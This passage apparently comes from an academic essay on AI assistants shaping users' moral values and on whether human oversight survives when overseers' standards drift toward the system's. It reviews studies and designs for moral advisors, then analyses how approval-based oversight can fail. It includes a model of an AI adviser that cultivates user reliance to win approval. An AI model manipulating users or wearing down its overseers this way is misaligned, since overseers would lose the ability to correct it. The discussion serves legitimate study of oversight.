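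Kanwal and Tran introduce the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the comparison policy instead. With a cap of 0.10, the assistant would break the rule in the third month, even though Hugh's score never rose by more than 0.05 in a month. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's distance with the previous month's. The formula also averages Hugh's possible scores, so a system that was equally likely to push him towards family or towards work, by the same amount, would count as having no influence.

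Developers could fix these details, but choosing the comparison policy is a moral question. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the comparison in some settings and a human tutor in education. Compared with no assistant, Hugh's assistant moved him by 0.30, but compared with a good friend who listened to him every night, the difference may be small, because the friend would also have asked about his daughters. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate comparison when a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence, since leaving that person alone may not protect their agency.

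They also leave the distance measure and all the limits unspecified, and say that their five conditions are only one possible set. Two developers could therefore adopt the framework and reach opposite verdicts on Hugh. The framework's advantage is that each developer would have to state their assumptions, which others could then dispute.

### Telling a change from noise

All these tests assume that someone can tell when a person's values have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied how stable moral judgments are when nobody is trying to influence them. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, alcohol consumption and past violent crimes.

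Participants judged sixty pairs per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order each time so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, between 6 and 20 per cent of their answers to a repeated pair differed from their own usual answer, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when each patient had several points in their favour.

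Chance alone could produce figures like these. Someone with a steady 90 per cent chance of choosing patient A will choose the other patient about one time in ten without changing her mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is not just random, because people were less consistent on pairs they found harder. But a person with fixed values would also waver most between patients she considered nearly equal. The statistical models they fitted to each participant's choices in each session provide better evidence of real change. A participant's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

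Keswani and colleagues also divided participants into four groups according to how stable their answers and their models were. The 147 people who were stable in both respects relied on fewer features of the patients as the study went on. They may have been tired and looked for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system trained on their choices should ignore the later ones in the first case and follow them in the second, but the choices are the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices.

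The choices of unstable participants were considerably harder to predict. A model trained on each participant's choices had an error rate on new pairs that was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for those who were stable in both. The study lasted two weeks at most, and its participants were lay people answering questions about imaginary patients, so it cannot show how much moral views drift over six months of real life. Larger changes seem likely over longer periods, and some of them will have nothing to do with AI.

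A developer that surveyed Hugh once in January and once in July could therefore mistake the effects of a bad week at work for a change in his values. It would have to survey him several times in each month and compare him with similar people who had not used the assistant. It would also have to ask him why his answers had changed, and check his explanation, since he may have worked it out in conversation with the assistant.

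## May an AI system try to improve people's values?

Hugh's assistant changed his priorities without anyone intending it. A developer might also try to change people's values because it thinks different values would make them better people or give them better lives. Someone who favours this can agree that manipulation is usually wrong and still deny that respect for autonomy requires leaving everyone's values alone.

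### The case for improvement

People who have never had much often learn to want little, and Elster called the preferences they form adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti thought the beatings were bad but saw them as something women had to put up with. Nussbaum also describes women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had too little food and no reliable clean water, but began to protest only after a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation.

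An assistant aligned with Vasanti's preferences might help her placate her husband. This would hardly respect her authority over her own life, because her husband and the customs around them did much to shape those preferences. *Constructive Alignment* notes that feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take people's preferences about work, care and obedience at face value where power is unequal.

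Nussbaum's remedy is mainly to give people real options, such as education, property and physical safety, and let them decide how to use them. Her argument therefore supports an assistant that tells Vasanti about shelters, loans and the law more clearly than one that works on her feelings until she resents her husband. Outsiders can also misjudge a preference. The philosopher Uma Narayan writes about women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who disliked parts of their life in seclusion but also valued the standing it gave them. They had made a bargain under pressure, and an assistant that sees only what a woman types could easily mistake such a bargain for a lack of self-respect.

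When a person's values harm others, the case for changing those values doesn't depend on what is good for that person. Societies also routinely shape values on purpose. Parents teach honesty, schools teach tolerance, and health services try to make smokers want to stop. If teachers may do this, anyone who objects to AI systems doing it needs to explain the difference.

Sarah Conly defends paternalism more generally in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people often defeat their own aims because they predictably misjudge risks and give too much weight to the present, so governments should sometimes forbid bad choices, such as buying cigarettes. She would allow a ban only if the activity conflicts with people's own long-term goals, the ban works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no other measure would prevent the activity more efficiently.

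Conly's argument covers people's means, not their ends. She would stop a smoker who wants a long life from buying cigarettes, but she would not make him value a long life. She can therefore use his own goals to check whether a ban has helped him. Someone who extends her argument to ends, on the grounds that people are just as unreliable about those, loses this check because they want to replace the goals it relies on. Improving a person's values requires a standard that does not come from that person. There is such a standard for cruelty, if anything is ever wrong, but it is much harder to find one for how Ana should rank love and work.

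### From drugs to conversation

Philosophers have already debated many of the same issues about using drugs to improve people's morals. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved in small groups, where people needed to care mainly about relatives, neighbours and the near future. Technology now lets a few people kill millions, and lets billions damage the climate through acts that each seem harmless. Persson and Savulescu think moral education works too slowly to remove these dangers, so they want researchers to look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, attribute to them the view that such treatment should be compulsory if humanity is to survive.

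In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris had already objected to their earlier papers. He argued that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing, and that people must be free to fall, as Milton's God says Adam and Eve were. Harris also doubts that a drug could remove only the bad dispositions, because strong aversion to a person may be prejudice or a fitting response to what that person has done. He would rather improve people's knowledge and reasoning.

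Persson and Savulescu answer that a treated person would still act for reasons, as naturally kind people do. They add that nobody considers kind people unfree because they could not bring themselves to torture someone. They also imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes an intention only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder. People who never form such intentions would never be affected. The machine would take away the freedom to commit those wrongs, but they think saving lives could justify that loss.

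Harris's main objection barely applies to conversation, since a person who has argued with a chatbot can still do wrong. Unlike a drug, conversation can also give her reasons. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, mention propranolol, a heart drug that may reduce implicit racial bias but gives nobody a reason to treat people equally.

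Other objections to biomedical enhancement also apply to AI. Somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement, whatever the method. Another objection is the bootstrapping problem. If a treatment changes the dispositions a person relies on to make moral judgments, she has no independent standpoint from which to tell whether it worked. Giubilini and Savulescu think software has an advantage because people can examine advice more easily than their own dispositions. They admit that this doesn't solve the problem, since a user would judge the advice by the same principles she gave the software. The advantage shrinks further if the conversations have changed those principles. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that the main biomedical and AI proposals disregard autonomy, and that the aim should be to improve people's capacity to decide rather than their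 behaviour.

Moral influence through conversation is worse than a drug in one respect, because it is harder to notice and therefore harder to refuse. A patient knows when she swallows a pill, but an AI assistant can influence a user's values while helping with a tax return, without telling the user.

### Two designs for a moral assistant

Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor that applies the user's own principles. They model it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who judges from no particular person's point of view, the advisor gives conditional verdicts of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Users who cannot state their principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the software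 would work out rules from their answers. They could also choose a ready-made version, such as one designed by Catholic experts.

Lara and Deckers object that this leaves the user too passive. She only has to accept or reject the result, without understanding how it follows from her values, so if the machine stopped working, her judgment would be little better than before she used it. She would also have little reason to question those values. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer the second complaint. If the advisor told a committed utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give more than she does now, or that she is not a utilitarian after all. But *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* points out that people's values often change and that people do not always recognise the values they hold, which makes any fixed list of values a doubtful starting point.

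Lara and Deckers prefer a Socratic assistant, which questions users and leaves every judgment to them. Suppose Beth, Ana's colleague and friend, dispenses the wrong dose, and Ana catches the error before it reaches the patient. Beth is on a final warning and begs Ana not to report it.

| Stage | Artificial moral advisor | Socratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ana ranks her principles: patient safety, then honesty, then loyalty | Ana gives her own answer: she should keep quiet, because Beth is a friend |
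| Facts | It finds out how often such errors recur and how the hospital treats staff who report them | It asks whether she knows how often such errors recur, and supplies the evidence |
| Reasoning | It compares each option with her principles | It asks what she means by loyalty, and whether she would cover for a colleague she disliked |
| Result | It recommends reporting the error, and ranks asking Beth to report it herself second | Ana changes her answer or gives better reasons for it |
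| Afterwards | Ana follows the advice, rejects it or revises her principles | It advises her on how to carry out her decision |

The advisor could steer Ana even if it applied her ranking faithfully. Suppose it rates each option out of ten. Reporting the error scores 10 for safety, 10 for honesty and 2 for loyalty, while asking Beth to report it scores 8, 7 and 9. If the software turns Ana's ranking into weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reporting wins by 8.4 to 7.9. With weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, asking Beth wins by 8.0 to 7.5. Both sets of weights match her ranking, so whoever chooses the weights determines which option wins.

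Giubilini and Savulescu also want experts to install "moral filters" that would stop the advisor from recommending acts such as theft or killing. Some filters are clearly necessary, because without them the advisor would help even a psychopath act on his values. But they describe an advisor that follows each user's principles as a first step towards a less relativistic one, which could suggest other values, report what admired moral leaders had chosen, and perhaps try to persuade the user. Such an advisor would be an attempt to improve Ana's values, and her original ranking would no longer justify its advice.

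A language model might not even meet their requirement of consistency. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to affirm a user's point of view, and that asking for the verdict before the reasons, for example, may change what a model treats as relevant. Ana might then get one answer by describing Beth as a friend in trouble and another by describing her as a careless colleague.

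The Socratic assistant could steer Ana by questioning one answer harder than the other. If it asked ten questions whenever she wanted to protect Beth and two whenever she wanted to report her, the conversation would favour reporting even if every question were fair. The "thinking partners" that moved people's priorities in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues also had instructions not to recommend anything. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to tell users when their judgments depart from common sense or the law. As *AI Moral Enhancement* observes, this brings in some moral content. In a society that accepted slavery, the assistant would prompt abolitionists, but not slaveholders, to reconsider their views.

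Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to be more persuasive than a human discussion partner, partly because people would trust it more. They suggest increasing this trust by giving the software personality traits like the user's. That is hard to reconcile with their aim, because a similar personality gives the user no reason to believe what the assistant says. Their design is still better than the advisor for developing Ana's judgment. The advisor's advantage is that Ana or an auditor could inspect its weights, whereas a slant in the assistant's questions would show up only across many conversations.

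### Do people follow moral advice from AI?

The case for conversation over drugs depends on people responding to reasons, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each of the 1,269 participants in their analysis first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. All the advice came from ChatGPT, but half the conditions attributed it to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the percentage who then thought it right to push.

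| Stated source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor | No | 78 | 19 |

The advice had an enormous effect, but neither the argument nor the source had a statistically significant one. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and find justifications afterwards. They ran the experiment in 2023 with answers ChatGPT had given in December 2022, and it had since stopped taking sides on this dilemma. Participants had nothing at stake, and few people ever face such a choice.

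Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found a similar result in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas that set a person's own interests against someone else's. Participants rated human advisors as more trustworthy than AI but found both equally persuasive. In a second study, it made no difference whether the model had previously given good or poor advice. In a third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, though absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive.

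Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to any answer that seems good enough. This is plausible, but a recommendation given without reasons can also prompt someone to think of the reasons herself. If a friend says only "you should call your mother", most people can work out why. The finding that absurd reasons weaken advice also suggests that people read the reasons they are given with some care.

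Distrust of AI advisors does little to protect people from their influence. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people, who trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones and trusted both kinds less when they gave utilitarian advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human. But participants in Landes and colleagues' study followed AI advice despite trusting it less. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 people were shown ChatGPT's objections to their answers, and general trust in AI did not predict whose judgments changed.

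*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a developer could change people's moral outlook. The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that looked for the best overall consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

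Half the dilemmas are congruent, which means that the harm does too little good for either theory to allow it. In the incongruent half, the harm has better consequences overall, so the theories conflict. The usual formulas separate two inclinations:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

U measures the utilitarian inclination and D the rule-based one. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and five of the ten incongruent ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83.

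Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study by Teng and colleagues, because regression to the mean would affect both groups alike. But the gap on D shrank by about two-fifths. Participants also judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so they may have remembered conclusions without adopting a general principle. Lyu and colleagues therefore go too far in describing "deep internalization" with only slight decay.

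A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence extended to new questions. The chatbots discussed only the dilemmas, and participants then rated 11 proposed policies. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot had a stronger rule-based inclination than a control group, and that inclination predicted less support for policies as different as abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect. The result suggests some transfer, but it comes from a mediation analysis, which can find an indirect effect even when the groups' overall ratings do not differ.

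Krügel and colleagues could move most people towards either verdict on the bridge dilemma, and Lyu and colleagues could strengthen people's support for either of two rival moral theories. If the same method works equally well in opposite directions, a user's agreement is not evidence that the system has improved her values.

### A racist adult

Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write polite refusals to every applicant with an African name. The assistant should decline. This does not violate the landlord's autonomy, because his authority over his own life does not entitle him to assistance in wronging others. Declining does not change his opinions, and he can still see what has stopped him and dispute it.

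Changing the values behind the request would go much further, because his racism also affects whom he befriends, how he votes and what he thinks when he is alone. The harm to applicants justifies stopping the refusals, but it doesn't justify anything beyond preventing that harm. Altering his values would also take away the values that might have led him to object to the change. Even the God Machine would change only an intention to commit a grave wrong and leave the rest of his character alone.

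A fair reply is that he can write the letters himself, and that only different values would make him stop. Courts sometimes order violent offenders to attend programmes meant to change their attitudes. But a court acts after a conviction, and the offender knows what the programme is for and can appeal. A software company has no comparable authority over its customers.

The assistant may still argue with him. It can say that the refusals are wrong and answer his claims about African tenants with evidence, and it need not pretend that racism and equality are equally reasonable. Open argument can achieve a good deal. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. Racism often rests partly on false beliefs, and correcting them does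 not wrong him. A lecture, however, might provoke reactance. If he remains unconvinced, applicants will still need the law to protect them.

### A child

A ten-year-old has few settled values to override, and somebody has to help her form some. If she asks a homework assistant whether she can tell a friend's secret, a neutral answer would be unhelpful. The assistant can tell her that breaking a promise hurts people, but that she should tell an adult about some secrets, such as one that means a friend is in danger.

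The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she can exercise them, and should not close off too many of the lives she might choose. This supports teaching her honesty and fairness, which she will need in nearly any life, and letting her family, and later her, decide questions such as which religion is true. By the same argument, her parents can reasonably ask for an assistant that respects their faith, but not for one that hides from her that other people live differently.

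Her later approval would show even less than Hugh's, because she will judge her upbringing mostly by standards it gave her. Dependence is also a greater risk for her. Lara and Deckers cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines lose the skill of making them. A child who does so might never acquire it. Socratic questions therefore suit older children well, but a four-year-old who hits her brother needs someone to tell her to stop.

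Parents and teachers may shape a child's values because they are responsible for her, know her and answer to others for how they treat her. An AI assistant has no such standing of its own. It may help these adults raise a child under their direction, but its developer has no mandate to give millions of children the character the developer prefers.

### A person who asks to be changed

The landlord might instead become ashamed of his prejudice and ask an assistant to help him lose it. The case for improving someone's values is strongest here, because the standard is his own. His consent can justify methods that would otherwise be manipulative. Just as smokers go to hypnotists, a man who understands what he is asking for may choose daily reminders or flattering praise for each small success, even though neither gives him a new reason to give up the prejudice. He should be able to stop at any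 time, and his consent doesn't extend to anything else the developer would like to change about him.

A person's consent does less to justify changing their values when there is reason to doubt the wish behind it. If the assistant spent months making a woman feel too ambitious, her request for help in caring less about work is partly the assistant's doing. Other people may also have a claim to the person keeping the value. A father who wants to stop caring about the children he left behind cannot consent on their behalf.

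Vasanti's case is harder. Suppose she asks an assistant to help her feel content with her marriage. *Constructive Alignment* describes how bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness by assessing a person's capacity to consent. Vasanti would probably pass this assessment, since she understands her situation and may have judged correctly that leaving is dangerous. The assistant would be paternalistic if it overrode her request by making her discontented, and it might put her at risk. But if it granted the request, it would complete the adaptation of her preferences that her husband began.

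The assistant can also refuse to make Vasanti content with being beaten and still let her decide whether to leave, because refusing to change someone is not the same as changing her in the opposite direction. It can tell her plainly that her husband has no right to beat her, explain where she could find help and money of her own, and help her stay safe if she stays.

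## Can human oversight work if AI shapes the overseers' values?

An assistant will help Vasanti in this way only if its developer builds it to. Human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop an AI system, is supposed to catch an assistant that behaves differently. But a system that shapes people's values can also shape the values its overseers judge it by. Oversight can still work if overseers judge the system partly by standards from a source it has not influenced. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on oversight, does not require this.

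### Three accounts of oversight

People who call for oversight want different things from it. Baum and Laux (2026) write in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the usual terms, such as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", have become "vexingly ambiguous".

On one account, oversight is a safety check on what a system produces. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the claim that its main objective is to reduce risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight likewise aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and halt them with a stop button or similar means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027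 to the high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, such as medical devices.

Oversight can also be a form of self-government, a way for people to keep control of the systems that influence their lives. The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's expert group, treat "human agency and oversight" as a single requirement, the first of seven. It says that AI systems should help people make informed decisions and that people should be able to oversee the systems. The pairing makes most sense if overseeing a system is a way of exercising agency. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) extends the idea, arguing that oversight includes shaping the conditions under which systems evolve as well as evaluating their outputs.

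On a third account, the people affected by a decision have a right to oversight, meaning they can demand reasons and a fresh decision. The expert group covered this under accountability, where it asked for accessible redress. Article 14 gives affected people no role. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, two competent people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but the person identified has no say in the check. Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish the respect individuals show one another from recognition by institutions, most importantly through law. A right to contest decisions would be the institutional kind.

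The accounts have different implications if software becomes better at oversight than people. Suppose a monitoring program catches 95 per cent of harmful answers and human reviewers catch 80 per cent. Someone who wants oversight only for safety should let the program take over. Someone who wants self-government would object that people had lost control, however well the program worked. A person contesting a decision would still want somebody who must respond to her and can change the result.

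Value-shaping can affect even a simple safety check. A stop button works whatever the overseer believes, but she has to decide when to press it, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes judgments about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer whose values have shifted may still appear to meet all four. She can stop the system, understands it, concentrates on her work and sincerely wants to prevent harm, but she now counts different things as harm.

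Article 14 requires suppliers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which leads overseers to approve answers without checking them properly. A reminder to be careful would not help an overseer whose values have shifted, because she may check every line and still approve an answer that now seems right to her.

### When approval stops correcting a system

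Human approval can correct an AI system only if the standards people judge it by are at least partly independent of that system. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* makes a similar point about trust. How closely operators monitor a machine depends partly on how reliable it has seemed to them, so their monitoring is not an independent safeguard.

Suppose Ana's hospital gives its staff an assistant for difficult questions at work, such as whether to report a colleague's error. Six senior staff review its answers and also use it themselves. Before using it, they would have given candour a weight of 0.8 against loyalty, on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant gives it 0.4. If using the assistant moves their weight halfway towards its own, they will judge its answers by a weight of 0.6 and notice only half the original gap. The developer then retrains the assistant to match them, at 0.6.

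The outcome depends on whether anything renews the original standard. If the reviewers' colleagues, patients and professional training keep pulling them back towards 0.8, their next standard will be halfway between 0.8 and 0.6. The assistant will then move to 0.7, then 0.75, and approach 0.8. If nothing renews the standard, the reviewers' standard and the assistant's will meet at 0.6, and the correction will stop halfway because the reviewers will be satisfied.

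The hospital cannot see these weights, only that the reviewers approved 60 per cent of answers in January and 80 per cent in July. In January, the reviewers rejected many answers for advising staff to settle errors privately. By July, either the assistant has stopped giving this advice or the reviewers have stopped objecting to it, and the hospital cannot tell which from the approval rate.

To find out, the hospital could recruit a panel of pharmacists and nurses who have never used the assistant. It would remove the dates from the January and July answers, mix them together and have the panel rate them all.

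| What changed | Panel's approval of January answers | Panel's approval of July answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | 60% | 80% |
| Only the reviewers' standards | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 68% |

If both the answers and the standards changed, as in the last row, better answers account for 8 of the 20 points and shifted standards for the other 12. The hospital would need a large sample to confirm this. With 100 answers from each month, the standard error of the panel's 8-point difference is nearly 7 points, so chance could easily have produced it. With 1,000 from each month, the standard error is about 2 points.

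The reviewers' standard can change without getting worse. They may have learned, for example, that staff admit more errors when a colleague approaches them privately first. The panel can show that the reviewers' standard has changed, but the hospital would still have to ask them why and test their reasons.

The hospital could also measure results, such as how often the same dispensing errors recur. *Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should align AI with, points out that a system can win a rater's approval by producing whatever the rater rewards, but it can't improve an outcome through flattery. The measurement may still fail to capture the outcome, and the paper recommends setting the measure before the system produces anything. Counting the errors would settle the factual part of the dispute, but not how much loyalty to a colleague matters.

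Unexposed panels may also become hard to find. The hospital could use each panel only a few times, since rating hundreds of answers exposes its members to the assistant. Panel members may also use rival assistants that share the same slant.

### People who review a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment much like the hospital's panel. It recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly a set of 200 about health and vaccination in New York. Annotators chose the themes that applied to each excerpt, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model, in most cases OpenAI's GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

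Unaided annotators' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Seeing the suggestions raised the overlap even when they were labelled as coming from AI.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's agreement with each set of human labels, with 1 meaning complete agreement. It scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from differences in the human labels. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while annotators with suggestions found 19.

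Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Annotators with suggestions worked no faster, did about as well on basic comprehension questions, and in most comparisons felt more confident. The suggestions may even have improved some labels, since the unaided annotators often disagreed with one another. But a developer who used the assisted labels to evaluate GPT-4 would have counted all the rise as accuracy.

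Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to sway than experts, but *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports a similar pattern among expert annotators, whose agreement with a model rose from 43.9 to 71.5 per cent when they could see its suggestions. Both studies measured judgments made while the suggestions were on the screen. They show that reviewing a model's work can bring people's standards closer to the model's, but they don't show that it changes people's values or that the effect lasts.

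### Overseers of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, are harder to oversee than chatbots. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in.

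An agent may ask its user to approve so many actions that she stops reading the requests closely. She also does less of the underlying work and loses the skill to judge it. If the developer treats her approvals as signs of success, training will favour whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. These make problems harder for her to notice, so her next approvals will be even less informative, and all of this can happen without anyone intending it.

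The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Some of that research concerns real work. An observational study found signs of lost skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies, and experienced programmers who supervised coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. The finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI is less relevant, because it is little evidence of whether they could oversee an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the full feedback loop as potential, and the studies they cite support its separate links but not the loop as a whole.

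An adviser can have an incentive to increase people's reliance on it even if they never tire. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice, which people are always free to ignore. In the model, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice grows with use. If the adviser earns approval in every round, its best policy is to cultivate reliance once its horizon is long enough. In one example, the best policy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A developer who tested the adviser only in short sessions would therefore miss the problem. A cap on influence limits the loss, and sufficiently frequent memory resets remove the incentive, but neither restores what the person has already lost. These results are theoretical and do not show how close any real assistant is to such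 a threshold.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, mostly to protect overseers' attention and skill. Some could also help when their values have shifted.

| Remedy | How it works | Use against shifted values |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a view first | The overseer writes down her own judgment before she sees the agent's | Shows drift if someone compares her records over several months |
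| Planted errors | Managers insert known mistakes and see whether she catches them | Works only where people agree on what counts as a mistake |
| Tracking her reviews | Software records whether she approves faster or disagrees less often | Shows a change but not its cause |
| Rotation | She spends time on other tasks, or on the same task without AI | May let other influences renew her standard |
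| Separate roles | She gains nothing from approving the agent's work | Removes a motive to approve but leaves her standard as it is |

A tired overseer who misses a deleted file will admit her mistake when somebody points it out, but one whose values have changed will defend her approval, so training her to concentrate will not change her decision. Some of the remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge the overseers' performance.

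Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point to a real difference: a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan she must keep in mind. They also say that agents are improving faster than people can adapt, but offer little evidence about how quickly people adapt.

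Others think better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that using them requires the judgment that automation weakens, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. For value-shaping, they could have made a stronger reply. An explanation of why an answer is good is also an argument for the values behind it, so more explanation may mean more influence.

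The most ambitious objection is that successful alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on human preferences cannot make up for weak oversight if the raters are already worn down, because it would reward the conditions that wore them down. They would therefore accept such training as part of oversight only if someone audits the raters' approval against independent measures of the quality of oversight. Planted errors could measure overseers' skill, and a panel like the hospital's could measure their values.

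A defender of alignment could respond that a truly aligned system would not wear down its overseers. This may be right, but people would still need an independent way to establish that a system was aligned, and the audit would provide part of it.

### Restricting influence that a user wants

Suppose Tomas is preparing to enter a monastery and asks an AI assistant to help him care less about his career. He understands what he is asking for and can stop whenever he likes. A reviewer at the company that runs the assistant notices how often he returns, decides that he has become dependent and switches the feature off. Even if she has excellent judgment, her oversight of the system has limited his control over his own values.

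Developers and governments can restrict influence in the same way, often with good reason, such as preventing serious harm to others. The reviewer would also have good reason to restrict it if the assistant had produced Tomas's wish to change, but not if she merely disliked monastic life. In practice, these two reasons are hard to separate, because someone who thinks religious withdrawal is unhealthy may see dependence in what a monk would consider a vocation.

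Leaving everything to users isn't neutral either. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users may unknowingly adopt a model's values, which would give a few developers the most influence.

Government oversight needs particular care because people can change assistants more easily than countries. If officials decide which values an assistant may encourage, they gain the same power over citizens' values that makes companies' control objectionable on Pettit's account. The Chinese curriculum reform shows that governments sometimes use such power. Rules about method, such as bans on manipulation, are therefore easier to defend than rules about which values people may come to hold. Requiring assistants to disclose their aims and let users stop would protect Tomas without preventing him from becoming a monk.

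He should also be able to appeal the reviewer's decision to someone else. She could then learn that she had misunderstood him, and the company would have to give a reason that someone who did not share her view of religion could assess.

### Deferring to present overseers

An AI system that obeys its overseers perfectly can still keep their mistakes in place. In the 1950s, many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Suppose they had overseen an AI assistant that advised junior doctors. They would have approved its advice to hide the diagnosis, and the junior doctors would have learned from it and later become overseers. The overseers could have changed the assistant at any point, but they would have seen little reason to.

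Training can cause lock-in by holding a system to someone's initial preferences, but here the lock-in comes from an institution that keeps producing overseers who agree with its system. *Position* includes concerns about anchoring advanced AI to current human values in its list of long-term dangers. It also argues that any cultural distortion in a system's training gains influence as the system becomes more capable.

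Rules that people set in advance can have the same effect. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that intervening in real time or afterwards reaches its limits with AI agents, so people should also set terms beforehand, including when an agent must hand a decision to a person. Ana's hospital could decide in January that a person must review any advice not to report an error. The rule would still apply in July, even if the assistant had persuaded the reviewers by then. But it would also apply if the reviewers had changed their minds for good reasons, so the rule should have an expiry date, and people who did not write it should help review it.

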